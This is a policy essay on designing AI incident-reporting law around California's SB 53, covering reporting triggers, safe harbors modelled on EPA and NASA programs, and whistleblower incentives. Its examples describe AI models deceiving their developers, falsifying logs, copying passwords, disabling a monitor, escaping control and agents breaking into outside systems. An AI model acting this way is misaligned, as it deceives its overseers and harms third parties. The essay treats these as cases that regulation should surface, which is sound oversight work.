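Any list of actions will become outdated as models change, and California has no quick way to update its definition of a critical safety incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting January 1, 2027, whether to update three other definitions. These determine only which models and companies the act covers, and even for them the department can only make recommendations to the Legislature.

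Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the reporting rules, partly because some events will stop being informative once everyone understands them. But developers would then face changing rules, and the agency could narrow definitions under industry pressure as well as widen them. A legislature could let the agency add actions to the list after public consultation and move familiar ones from individual notices to periodic counts, but keep for itself the power to remove actions altogether. If the state received 30 notices about models copying passwords, the agency could require more detail about such cases within months, without waiting for a new act.

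## Choosing between the developer's discovery and outside harm as the trigger

On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California released recommendations that included wider reporting of safety incidents. The announcement does not specify what should trigger the wider duty. A legislature could require a report when the developer discovers misbehavior, when the misbehavior causes outside harm, or at some point in between. Its choice determines whether a developer benefits from not knowing about misbehavior, how early the state learns of it, which misbehavior stays hidden, and what lawyers can dispute.

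### What a harm trigger does well

If outside harm triggered the duty to report, a developer would gain little from not knowing about its model's misbehavior, because it can't control whether injured people notice their injuries. In the earlier example of the chemical plant, several people outside the company would know about the technician's injury, and a journalist might find the cause before any of them did.

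When outside harm is the trigger, the developer also keeps its reason to investigate early, as the earlier calculation showed, and has less reason to avoid written records. Writing down a fault that has hurt nobody does not start a reporting deadline, although the record could still become evidence in a later lawsuit.

California's wording loses part of this advantage. Its 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, even when the incident is an injury, so a developer that avoids learning of its model's role can argue that the deadline has not started to run. A drafter can prevent this by starting the deadline when anyone tells the developer that its model may have been involved.

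### What a harm trigger misses

Some misbehavior harms no one, so a reporting duty triggered by outside harm would never require the developer to tell the state about it. In the engineer's case, the developer would have to report only after a thief had used the copied passwords.

Arnold and Llerena argue that a law limited to deaths and massive damage would give the government and the public only information they will already have. They are right about catastrophes, because a state would find out that 50 people had died even if no one filed a report. The argument is weaker for smaller harms scattered across many places, which a state may not hear about unless someone reports them.

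Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed. The state would get earlier warning, but developers would again benefit from not knowing, because the developer may be the only honest party able to notice a theft that has caused no harm. Dropping the harm requirement therefore makes a minimum testing duty more important.

### Employers who do not report injuries

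Companies also evade reporting duties triggered by harm, even when the harm is as obvious as a broken leg. The best evidence comes from American workplaces. In 2014, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began requiring employers to report nearly every work-related hospital admission within 24 hours. Michigan adopted the rule in 2015 and also requires its 134 hospitals to report work-related injuries, so researchers can check employers' reports against the hospitals' reports.

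In *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (2023), Reilly, Wang and Rosenman matched the two sets for 2016 to 2018 by the worker's name, company, date and type of injury. They left out vehicle crashes, self-employed people and anyone admitted more than 24 hours after the injury. The two sets together included 2,887 hospitalized workers. Employers had failed to report 1,627 of them, or 56 percent, and their compliance did not improve significantly over the three years.

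The true gap may be larger. The total of 2,887 includes every valid employer report but only those unreported injuries that hospitals recorded, and hospitals missed 649 of the cases that employers reported. Employers had reported only 611, or 27 percent, of the 2,238 workers in the hospital records. That is the better estimate of the reporting rate if hospitals were equally likely to record reported and unreported injuries. It would be too low if some hospital records were not matched to their employer reports. However, hospitals found cases mainly through workers' compensation claims, and employers that avoid such claims may also avoid reporting to OSHA, which would make 27 percent too high.

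A state can learn through a harm trigger about injuries it would otherwise have missed, as with the 649 cases that only employers reported, which is also a partial answer to Arnold and Llerena's objection.

Reilly and colleagues could not determine how many employers deliberately ignored the rule. Some may not have known about it, and others may have thought that a compensation claim or an entry in their own injury log was enough. Employers with at least 250 staff reported 68 percent of hospitalizations, and those with ten or fewer reported 33 percent, so not knowing the rule probably explains some of the gap. Frontier developers have lawyers and can hardly claim not to know their reporting duties. Yet even the large employers had reported only 196 of the 408 cases in the hospital records, or 48 percent.

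Employers risked little by not reporting. Inspectors visited 465 of the workplaces and cited 112 for failing to report. Fines for all violations averaged $2,189 per inspection. At 246 of the workplaces, the hazard that had put someone in hospital was still there when the inspector arrived, often months later.

Compliance was also low with a separate duty to file yearly injury totals. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) compared OSHA's files with census data and estimated that employers filed for 35 percent of the workplaces covered in 2016 and 46 percent in 2018. In 2019, OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have filed and sent reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them. A missing yearly total is weaker evidence of concealment than a missing report of a particular injury, because the employer may just have neglected its paperwork.

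Employers can also avoid recording an injury by influencing how it is treated, since they don't have to record a minor injury that needs only first aid. According to the trade publication Reliable Plant, more than a third of the health practitioners in an earlier GAO survey had faced pressure from employers or workers to provide too little treatment so that the injury would go unrecorded.

AI developers would probably find injuries harder to hide than these employers did. A stranger injured by an AI model would have no reason to keep quiet for fear of losing his job, as an injured roofer might. The first death caused by an escaped model would also attract far more attention than a fall from a roof. But unlike the roofer, who knows his employer, someone injured by an AI model may have no idea which company trained it.

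### Disputing the cause and settling quietly

Employers sometimes leave an injury out of their records because they do not consider it work-related. An AI developer can also deny that its model caused a harm. California's act makes this possible because all three harm-based parts of its definition require a causal link. The act also excludes the risk of harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

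At the chemical plant, the developer could blame a broken sensor, an operator who connected the model to untested equipment, or a technician who ignored an alarm. It could also argue that the model never escaped anyone's control, because a network failure stopped the commands from arriving. Any of these might be true, but engineers could need months to find out which, and the report is due in 15 days.

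Road safety rules show one way to avoid disputes about cause. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, whether or not the system caused it. An AI statute could likewise require a notice whenever a frontier model was operating the equipment involved shortly before a serious injury. Some notices would cover injuries the model didn't cause, but writing two or three sentences is a small burden if it means no one has to settle the cause before deciding whether to report.

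A developer may also pay the injured person to keep quiet. Suppose it would lose $50 million if someone exposed an unreported injury, and the injury has a 50 percent chance of being exposed because the victim knows about it. Not reporting then costs $25 million on average, compared with $6 million for reporting. But if a $1 million settlement with a confidentiality clause cuts the chance of exposure to 5 percent, not reporting costs an average of $3.5 million including the settlement, so hiding the injury is cheaper than reporting it.

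The settlement would silence the person most likely to reveal a breach of the developer's duty to report, even though the duty would remain. SB 53 bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting dangers, but has no such ban for settlements with injured outsiders. A drafter could make any settlement term unenforceable if it stops someone from informing the state. The example of Michigan's hospitals suggests also collecting reports from someone who is not a party to the settlement. For AI, that might be the insurer that pays for the damage.

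### Outside evidence short of injury

A statute can also start the duty when someone outside the company finds evidence of misbehavior, even if nobody has been hurt. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Under such a rule, the intrusion would have been enough to start the duty.

This trigger would cover cases where a model breaks into another company's computers, uses stolen credentials, or uploads private files to public sites. It would apply earlier than a harm trigger, and often where a harm trigger would not apply at all. It would not cover the engineer's case, in which all the evidence was inside the company.

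The weak point of using outside harm as the trigger is identifying the developer. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but five days passed between its announcement and OpenAI's. A developer that hasn't been directly accused can wait to see whether it will be.

The state could shorten the wait by asking every frontier developer whether its agents were involved in the attack. It would send them the dates of the attack, the network addresses involved and any traces the agents had left, and each developer would have 72 hours to search its logs and reply. This would take little effort because the search is much narrower than a general hunt for misbehavior. A developer would have to answer yes, no, or that its logs were insufficient to tell, and that last answer would also be useful to an inspector. The rule would work only if developers had to keep logs of their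 agents' outside connections.

The question would also reveal details of the victim's security to its competitors, so the victim should approve what the state sends. Arnold and Llerena would also let governments warn other vulnerable companies. Those companies could then check their systems for the same intruder, which would make outside detection more likely and so give every developer more reason to investigate its models.

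### Reports from the public

Cal OES's reporting portal is already open to the public, so the owner of a hijacked website could use it without waiting for the developer to admit anything.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine industries and explains that multiple reporting channels are useful because different people know about different incidents, and sometimes know different things about the same one. For instance, one study estimated that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent.

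That record is far better than Michigan's, though having more reporting channels may not be the main reason. A pilot who reports hitting a goose admits no fault, while an employer that reports a worker's fall may prompt an inspection. The comparison supports seeking reports from people who have nothing to lose by making them, which for AI means victims, users and the owners of affected computers.

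SB 53 makes poor use of reports from the public. Cal OES "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and the yearly summary leaves out any public report it hasn't reviewed. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the reports shared with legislators may have trade secrets removed. Because the reports are confidential, someone whose report goes unread would have no easy way to show that the state had received a warning.

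The form also has the same questions for the public as for developers. The website's owner knows that something broke in and what it changed, but cannot know whether the developer was using the model internally or how much the event raised the risk of a catastrophe.

A public form should ask only what the person saw, when they saw it, and what evidence they kept. The state should have to read every report and send each credible one to the developer, whose deadline would run from the day it received the report. Even 10,000 reports a year, at 15 minutes each, would take 2,500 hours, which is less than two full-time employees work in a year.

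Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), recommend mandatory reports for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. They warn that a broad or vague duty could discourage people from taking part or leave the state with too many poor reports. This division suits the public, who lose little by reporting, but it suits hidden deception less well, because a developer that would lose $6 million by reporting has little reason to report voluntarily.

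### Flaws that outside researchers find

A researcher can sometimes find a flaw before it causes any incident. Wei and Heim distinguish a flaw, which is a condition of the system, from an event that caused harm and from a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A model's tendency to falsify logs when it fails a task is a flaw. It would be a near miss if the model falsified a hospital's medication log and a nurse corrected the entry before it harmed a patient.

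Wei and Heim group a 2025 proposal by Longpre and colleagues on disclosing AI flaws with studies of practical matters such as documentation. A reporting law also has to settle what a developer must do in response to a flaw report, and such reports have little effect under current law. Suppose a researcher builds a simulated workplace and shows that a public model lies about editing its logs. The deception clause covers only deception "against the frontier developer", but the model deceived the researcher. The clause also exempts evaluations designed to elicit the behavior, and it doesn't limit that exemption to the developer's own tests. The researcher's finding is therefore not a reportable critical safety incident, even though it is good evidence of a dangerous flaw.

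A statute could require the developer to act on the finding without treating it as an incident. The developer would have to try to reproduce the flaw within a set period, search its logs for the same behavior outside tests, and record the results. If the search found any, the ordinary duty to report would apply. The developer could no longer claim it had no reason to look. Because developers use similar methods, the state should also be able to share the finding with the developer's competitors once the developer has had time to fix the flaw.

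Outside researchers can usually test only released models, so they will miss flaws that appear in an unreleased model or inside a company's own systems. Embedded assessors can see more, but a developer can decline to renew their contracts, just as it can close a researcher's account. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators before the act passed. A flaw-reporting rule needs both protection from retaliation and safe harbors, or reports will come mainly from researchers who do not depend on the developer for access.

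No single trigger covers every kind of misbehavior, so a drafter should combine triggers. The discovery trigger is still needed for deception inside the company, and the other triggers make it harder for the developer to benefit from ignorance once any evidence has reached people outside the company.

| Trigger | Does ignorance help the developer? | When the state learns | What it misses | What the developer can dispute |
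|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's discovery | Yes, unless it has a duty to test | Possibly before any harm | Whatever the developer does not find, or hides | Whether the model deceived it, and when it knew |
| Injury or damage | Little | After the harm | Misbehavior without a victim | Whether the model caused the harm |
| Outside evidence of an intrusion | Little, if it must answer the state's questions | During the intrusion or soon after | Misbehavior inside the company | Whose model it was |
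| Report from the public | Little, if the state passes it on | When someone notices and reports | Anything an outsider cannot see or recognize | Whether the account is accurate |
| Researcher's flaw report | Little, if it must investigate | Possibly before any incident | Most flaws in unreleased models | Whether the flaw appears outside tests |

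## Protecting developers who investigate and report

A developer that investigates carefully will have more to report than one that does not, whatever triggers the reporting duty. A safe harbor can reduce that disadvantage. American regulators have offered safe harbors to pilots since the 1970s and to polluters since the 1990s, but California offers AI developers very little such protection.

### What SB 53 protects

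A safe harbor can give a company four kinds of protection.

| Protection | What it does | Does SB 53 provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Keeps the report from the public | Partly |
| Limits on use | Stops the state or private parties from using the report as evidence against the company | No |
| Lower fines | Reduces the penalty for a violation that the company reports | No, though fines depend on severity |
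| Immunity | Removes liability for the reported conduct | No |

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the public records law, so a journalist cannot get one by requesting it from the state. But the act has no provision to stop the Attorney General from using a report against the developer that filed it (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Private parties can also still sue, since the act does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and they can still obtain the developer's own copy of the report through discovery.

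A report may not stay confidential once the state shares it. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before sharing a report, but they may still send it to the federal government. A federal agency would then handle requests for its copy under federal records law, which has its own exemption for confidential business information, but the developer cannot be sure that exemption would keep the report confidential.

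A discount on fines would be hard to add to SB 53 because the act does not fine a developer for its model's misbehavior. A developer that finds deception and reports it on time may have done nothing that the act penalizes. It faces more risk from other laws, such as the consumer protection law that California used against OpenAI. A safe harbor for AI developers would therefore have to limit how others use a report, as well as reduce fines.

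### Fines that reward looking

The economic case for leniency was first made for people who already know what they have done. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991; journal version 1994) added self-reporting to the standard analysis of fines. Suppose a factory owner who dumps waste has a 10 percent chance of paying a $100,000 fine, or $10,000 on average. If the state lowers the fine to slightly less than $10,000 for owners who confess, they will confess, and dumping remains almost as unattractive as before. Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits. The state saves the effort of finding people who report themselves, and those people pay a known sum instead of risking a much larger one.

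An AI developer that has not searched its logs may know of no misbehavior to report. Guerrero and Innes (2008) note in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* that the fine for companies that report has to be even lower if they must first pay to find their violations. If finding each violation costs the factory owner $2,000, the fine for reporting it has to be below $8,000.

The Coors Brewing Company, in Colorado, had no such discount when it discovered, through a costly review of its own operations, that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the company's investigation. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use the case to introduce a problem that ordinary fines cannot solve.

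In one analysis, a company does not know what harm it is causing until it investigates, and investigating makes the regulator more likely to find out too. Suppose a leak does $10 million of harm and costs $4 million to repair. The regulator has a 50 percent chance of detecting an unrepaired leak if the company has investigated, and a 20 percent chance if it has not. With a $20 million fine, a company that has found the leak expects to pay $10 million if it leaves the leak alone, so it makes the repair. But a company that never investigates expects to pay only $4 million, the same as the repair would cost. Investigating saves it nothing and adds the cost of the investigation, even though the repair would leave society $6 million better off.

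Investigating can leave the company even worse off. If the repair costs $12 million, more than the harm, the company won't fix the leak even if it finds it. Investigating then raises its expected fine from $4 million to $10 million.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose raising the fine for companies that did not investigate. In this example, the fine would be $50 million, so a company that never looked would also expect to pay $10 million. The company would then gain $6 million by finding and repairing the $4 million leak, exactly what society gains, and would lose nothing by discovering the $12 million leak. This also answers the legal scholar David Dana's 1996 objection that immunity for audits would weaken companies' incentives to prevent violations, because the state can reward investigation while keeping the fine for known harm high.

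Arlen and Kraakman favor a rule for corporate crime that works in nearly the same way. It sets high penalties and reduces them for companies that monitor, investigate and report. They were concerned with a company that has to monitor its employees, whereas Pfaff and Sanchirico treat the company as a single actor that does not know what harm it causes. An AI developer has both problems, because it has to monitor a model that acts somewhat like an employee, and it may not know what the model has done.

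Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that the state can set fines as high as it needs to, whereas SB 53 limits them to $1 million per violation. They also recognize that a regulator may not be able to observe how hard a company looked for violations, so they suggest using indirect evidence, namely how the regulator detected the violation and whether the company disclosed and corrected it. If the law required AI developers to keep records of their searches, the state could base the fine on the search itself.

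### The EPA Audit Policy

EPA adopted its Audit Policy in December 1995 and revised it in 2000. The policy covers violations of the federal environmental laws that EPA administers. A penalty under these laws usually includes one part that recovers the money a company saved by breaking the law and a "gravity-based" part that punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. The policy reduces only the gravity-based part.

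EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) sets nine conditions:

1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law required.
3. It disclosed the violation in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law says so.
4. It did so before a regulator, a third party or a whistleblower revealed the violation or was about to.
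5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and remedied any harm.
6. It agreed to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at the facility in the previous three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the previous five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an existing order or settlement.
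9. The company cooperated with EPA.

A company that meets all nine conditions pays no gravity-based penalty. One that meets all but the first gets a 75 percent reduction. In either case EPA generally does not recommend prosecuting the company, though it may still recommend prosecuting individuals, and the Department of Justice makes the final decision. EPA also promises not to request audit reports routinely or use them to start investigations. EPA's current summary lists the same conditions and reductions, and now directs most disclosures to an online system.

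The rule on when discovery occurs would suit an AI law well. The 21 days begin once any of the company's officers, directors, employees or agents has objectively reasonable grounds to think that the company may have committed a violation, so it cannot wait for its lawyers to reach a conclusion. EPA advises unsure companies to disclose and let the regulator decide.

The policy rewards investigation less than disclosure. If the gravity-based penalty is $400,000, a company that finds the violation by chance and discloses it saves $300,000. A company that finds it through a regular audit and discloses it saves the full $400,000, but the extra $100,000 may not cover the cost of the audit. By contrast, under Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark solution, a company that had investigated would avoid the higher fine even if it neither fixed nor disclosed what it found.

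The second condition would cause problems if a state copied it for AI and also required a minimum level of testing, because it would deny developers leniency for almost everything they found through that testing. However, a company can qualify under EPA's condition even if the law required it to report the violation, as long as the law did not require the search that revealed it.

### Whether companies improved after disclosing

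Companies have used the policy widely. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and 88 percent of users who responded to an EPA survey said they would use the policy again. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, quotes EPA as saying that nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020. Popularity with companies is weak evidence that the policy works, since a company would naturally like a program that waives its fines.

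Toffel and Short (2008) provide better evidence in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. They studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and matched those that disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. Their matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They then compared changes in the two groups' accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank.

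Compared with the matched facilities, those that disclosed had 20 percent fewer abnormal releases afterward, or about 0.35 fewer a year against an earlier average of 1.7. Inspections of them also fell by 17 percent, although EPA had not promised to inspect them less. Toffel and Short (2011) report in the published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, that disclosing firms also improved their regulatory compliance.

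In the 2008 analysis, abnormal releases fell by 23 percent at facilities with clean recent records, but Toffel and Short found no significant improvement at facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action. Regulators did not significantly reduce inspections at those facilities either. A disclosure was therefore a useful sign of future behavior only when the regulator also considered the company's history. Regulators of AI developers will have little history to consult, because the laws are new and few developers have ever filed a report.

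The matching cannot remove every difference between the two groups. A plant manager who chose to disclose may already have been planning to replace old tanks. All of the matched facilities could also have used the policy, so the study doesn't show what would have happened without the offer of leniency. Toffel and Short note that earlier research found disclosure more likely at facilities that had recently faced closer scrutiny from regulators, which suggests that leniency works best alongside a credible threat of inspection. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that other research by Short similarly found that watching companies is more effective than warning them at getting them to keep a promise to police themselves.

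### State laws on privilege and immunity

Some states went much further than EPA. By 2000, 21 states had enacted some form of privilege for environmental audits, which keeps the information in an audit out of legal proceedings. Some also gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they found and corrected.

Guerrero and Innes compared toxic pollution and government inspections across states and industries from 1989 to 2003. They found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both, while sweeping immunity tended to increase both. Their explanation is that protection leads more companies to audit themselves but gives each less reason to prevent accidents, because an accident it reports will cost it less. Under sweeping immunity, the second effect was stronger.

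The finding on privilege is awkward for EPA, which firmly opposes privilege. EPA argues that it prevents states from investigating even the most serious violations and hides information from people who have been harmed. These objections can be right even if privilege reduced average pollution, because someone poisoned by a leak gains nothing from cleaner air elsewhere. Guerrero and Innes also used industry totals for each state, so they could not tell whether the companies that polluted less had audited themselves.

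A legislature should give more weight to the result on immunity than to the exact size of any discount. If a developer could deploy a poorly monitored model, report whatever went wrong and owe nothing, it would have little reason to monitor the model better.

### NASA's aviation reporting system

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA brought in NASA to receive the reports.

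Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report and may call the sender. They then remove identifying details from the report, return the part of the form that identifies the sender, and keep no copy of that part. They warn the FAA and others about hazards and add many of the anonymized reports to a public database.

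The system protects people in two ways. FAA regulations forbid the agency to use a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
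- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days

Accidents and crimes are outside the program altogether, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities with the sender's name attached.

People are more willing to confide in NASA because it has no power to punish anyone. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer what they know. They suggest that AI may need a separate system for each purpose. SB 53 only partly separates them, since the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but the Attorney General can also use them.

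Anonymity would be much weaker for AI. An anonymized account of a pilot who misheard an instruction could describe any of thousands of flights, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a few technical details might let a competitor recognize which one had the problem. NASA's system protects individuals, who mainly fear for their licenses, while developers also fear lawsuits and lost customers. The FAA runs a separate program for airlines and other companies that disclose their own violations. According to Wei and Heim, the FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers.

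The aviation system is popular and often cited as a model, but its effect on safety is hard to measure. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 GAO finding that the FAA and NASA had "no formal national evaluation program" to measure the system's effectiveness.

### Who might abuse the protection

A safe harbor can shield companies that deserve punishment. A developer might run a dangerous model for months, learn that a newspaper is about to expose it, and file a report the night before. EPA's fourth condition addresses this by denying leniency once someone else is about to discover the violation. Its policy also leaves companies criminally liable for violations that result from willful blindness, which would matter for a developer that had strong signs of a problem and put off investigating them.

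According to its own figures, EPA refused leniency because of harm fewer than a dozen times from 1995 to 2020, including once after an employee died. This may mean that companies seldom disclosed harmful violations, perhaps because they knew they would not qualify. If so, the exclusion denies these companies leniency but does not get their violations reported. An AI law that excludes serious harm from leniency still needs a penalty for concealing it.

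Companies can also report trivial matters to gain protection or goodwill. The violations disclosed to EPA included failures to file forms and label hazardous materials properly, along with more serious matters such as illegal waste shipments. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, a 2004 study, Pfaff and Sanchirico concluded that the typical violation disclosed under the policy was minor compared with those EPA found through its own enforcement. An AI developer could send hundreds of vague notices in the hope that one would cover whatever emerged later. The law can prevent this by protecting only the event the notice describes and withdrawing protection if the developer left out an important fact it knew.

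The hardest objection is that keeping the developer's report out of court may deprive people injured by a model of their best evidence. Federal law on accident investigations offers a partial answer. In lawsuits over plane crashes, it bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. An AI law could similarly keep the developer's notice to the state out of damages suits. Injured people would lose a convenient summary, but they could still use the activity logs, the transcripts and the engineer's original record.

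NASA's aviation safety reporting system is too protective a model for AI developers, because the FAA may not use even information derived from a report. If a similar rule treated a developer's logs as derived information, the developer could prevent the state from using them by attaching them to a notice.

### Terms for a safe harbor on model misbehavior

The Audit Policy is the better starting point for AI because it deals with companies and requires them to fix what they find. Several of its terms would need to change.

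| Question | EPA's answer | Suggested rule for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| When is a report too late? | After 21 days, or an earlier legal deadline | After the statute's own deadline, counted from the first employee's record |
| Does required monitoring qualify? | No | Yes, if the developer met the minimum testing duty |
| How fast must the company correct the problem? | Normally within 60 days | Contain it at once, and report progress on a fix within 60 days |
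| Do repeats qualify? | Not within three years at one facility | Yes, unless the developer failed to make a fix it had promised |
| Does serious harm qualify? | No | No, but prompt reporting should reduce the fine somewhat |
| Can the state use the findings? | Yes, though it does not routinely ask for audit reports | It can use the logs and records, but not the notice itself |

The EPA can expect a company to repair a leaking tank in 60 days because engineers know how to repair tanks. But there may be no known way to stop a model from tampering with its logs, so a developer might need to restrict the model's access, or stop using the model, while looking for a fix.

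The rule on repeat findings needs to change for a similar reason. Developers train successive models by similar methods, so a behavior that stopped in one model may return in the next. If a second finding ended the developer's protection, the developer would have a reason not to check whether its fix had worked.

Under these terms, the engineer's company would get the 75 percent reduction instead of the full one, because she noticed the four-minute gap by chance and EPA would not count that as systematic discovery. Counting from April 6, the company would have until April 27 to disclose. But shorter legal deadlines take precedence under EPA's policy, and New York and Illinois would require a report of a critical safety incident by April 9. The engineer replaced the passwords and paused the model within half an hour, which would satisfy a duty to contain the problem at once.

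The discount might be worth little. Suppose the gap occurred because the company had switched off monitoring that its safety framework promised. California could seek up to $1 million for breaking the framework, so the 75 percent reduction would save the company at most $750,000, compared with the $6 million reporting cost assumed in the earlier calculation. For a discount to matter, a legislature would have to raise the maximum penalty for developers that had not investigated, as Pfaff and Sanchirico propose, and keep the lower figure for those that had.

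Confidentiality needs limits too. Arnold and Llerena want clear rules to protect developers' intellectual property, but they criticize state laws that restrict how officials share what companies report about their internal use of AI. A warning about deceptive models has little value if it stays in one state agency. A better rule would let the state share the report if the recipient accepts the same limits on its use.

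A state can bind only its own officials and courts. A California safe harbor would not stop another state's attorney general from suing, or a federal court from admitting the report in a case under federal law. California, New York and Illinois could agree to honor one another's protections, but their agreement would not protect a developer in the rest of the country.

### Whether to protect public disclosure

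The Audit Policy protects only companies that disclose to EPA. If an AI law likewise protected only confidential reports to the state, a developer's lawyers would advise it to tell the state and nobody else. Outsiders could then lose the most informative evidence they have, because much of what they know about misaligned models comes from accounts that developers chose to publish. Arnold and Llerena warn that, as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. California's use of OpenAI's own publications in its lawsuit gives other developers a reason to share that concern.

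The safe harbor should cover public disclosure, but only if the developer gives the state the same information before or at the time of publication. Otherwise the developer could announce a finding in a vague blog post and claim to have reported it. The safe harbor should also cover findings that don't meet the legal definition of an incident, since most published cases of misbehavior don't seem to meet it.

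The protection for a published account should be narrower than the protection for a confidential notice. The state would agree not to treat the publication as an admission when seeking fines, but anyone could still quote it, investigate what it describes and use the underlying logs. Private parties could use it in court, as they can now. Published accounts influence customers and investors, and people who relied on a false one need a remedy.

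Finally, the protection should cover what a developer reveals about a failure, but not its claims about its precautions. A developer might publish that a model disabled its monitor in October, and add that its monitoring is now secure. The state could not use the account of the failure to seek a fine, but it could still penalize the developer for calling its monitoring secure without a good basis.

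## Protecting employees who report

A safe harbor makes reporting less damaging to a developer, but the developer may still do better by hiding a finding, especially if it has kept few written records. The finding then stays hidden only if every employee who knows about it stays silent. Whistleblower protection laws ban employers from punishing employees who report dangers or violations, and some add a cash reward. This protection raises g, the chance in the earlier calculation that a hidden finding comes out.

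### When protection discourages looking

Because the developer in the earlier example keeps no written record, hiding a finding costs it $2.5 million on average (a 5 percent chance of losing $50 million), while reporting costs $6 million. Its gain from looking is 0.1 × (10 − 2.5) − 0.5, or $0.25 million, so it searches its logs, fixes what it finds and tells nobody.

Suppose a new law protects employees and raises the chance of exposure to 25 percent. Hiding a finding then costs $12.5 million on average, so a developer that found something would report it. But the developer foresees this, and its gain from looking falls to −0.1, so it stops searching and prefers that its employees find nothing either. The state still gets no early report, and misbehavior that the developer used to fix stays in place.

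The result changes if employees can also report a company for not looking. Suppose the law requires a minimum amount of testing, and a developer that ignores this duty faces a 25 percent chance that an employee reports it and the state fines it $1 million. The expected penalty of $0.25 million raises the gain from looking to $0.15 million. The developer therefore goes back to looking, and it reports what it finds because hiding it would still cost more.

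| What employees can safely report | What the developer does | Chance of an early report | Chance that the behavior surfaces on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Looks, fixes and hides | None | 1% |
| Hidden findings | Does not look | None | 2% |
| Hidden findings and skipped tests | Looks, fixes and reports | 10% | 1% |

Outsiders rarely hear about a skipped test, but employees are unusually well placed to report one. The engineer who proposed the test remembers the refusal, and her whole team may know that a monitor was never switched on.

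Employees also find misbehavior by accident, as the engineer did when she noticed the four-minute gap while checking an unrelated error. Accidental discoveries make it riskier for a company not to look, which partly offsets the effect in the second row. A company can limit these discoveries by letting fewer people see the logs.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

The best-known study of who exposes corporate wrongdoing is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. It traced who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees revealed about 17 percent of the cases, auditors about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, about 7 percent.

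In 82 percent of the cases where the employee who blew the whistle was named, that employee said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on behalf of the federal government when it has been defrauded, and they typically receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. These suits are most useful in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 percent of the health care frauds in the sample and 14 percent of the others. However, health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, and the sample includes only frauds that somebody eventually revealed, so it cannot show how many stayed hidden.

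*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, provides a cleaner test of how rewards affect whistleblowing. American appeals courts sometimes interpret the False Claims Act differently, so a ruling can make rewards more or less attractive in one part of the country but not elsewhere. The study compared whistleblower suits before and after such rulings. Stronger financial incentives led to more suits, longer government investigations, and a larger share of suits that the government joined or that ended in a settlement. That share should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted baseless claims.

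Both studies are about fraud, which is illegal and usually has a victim who lost money. An employee at an AI company may have to report something that broke no law and has hurt nobody.

### Who can report under SB 53

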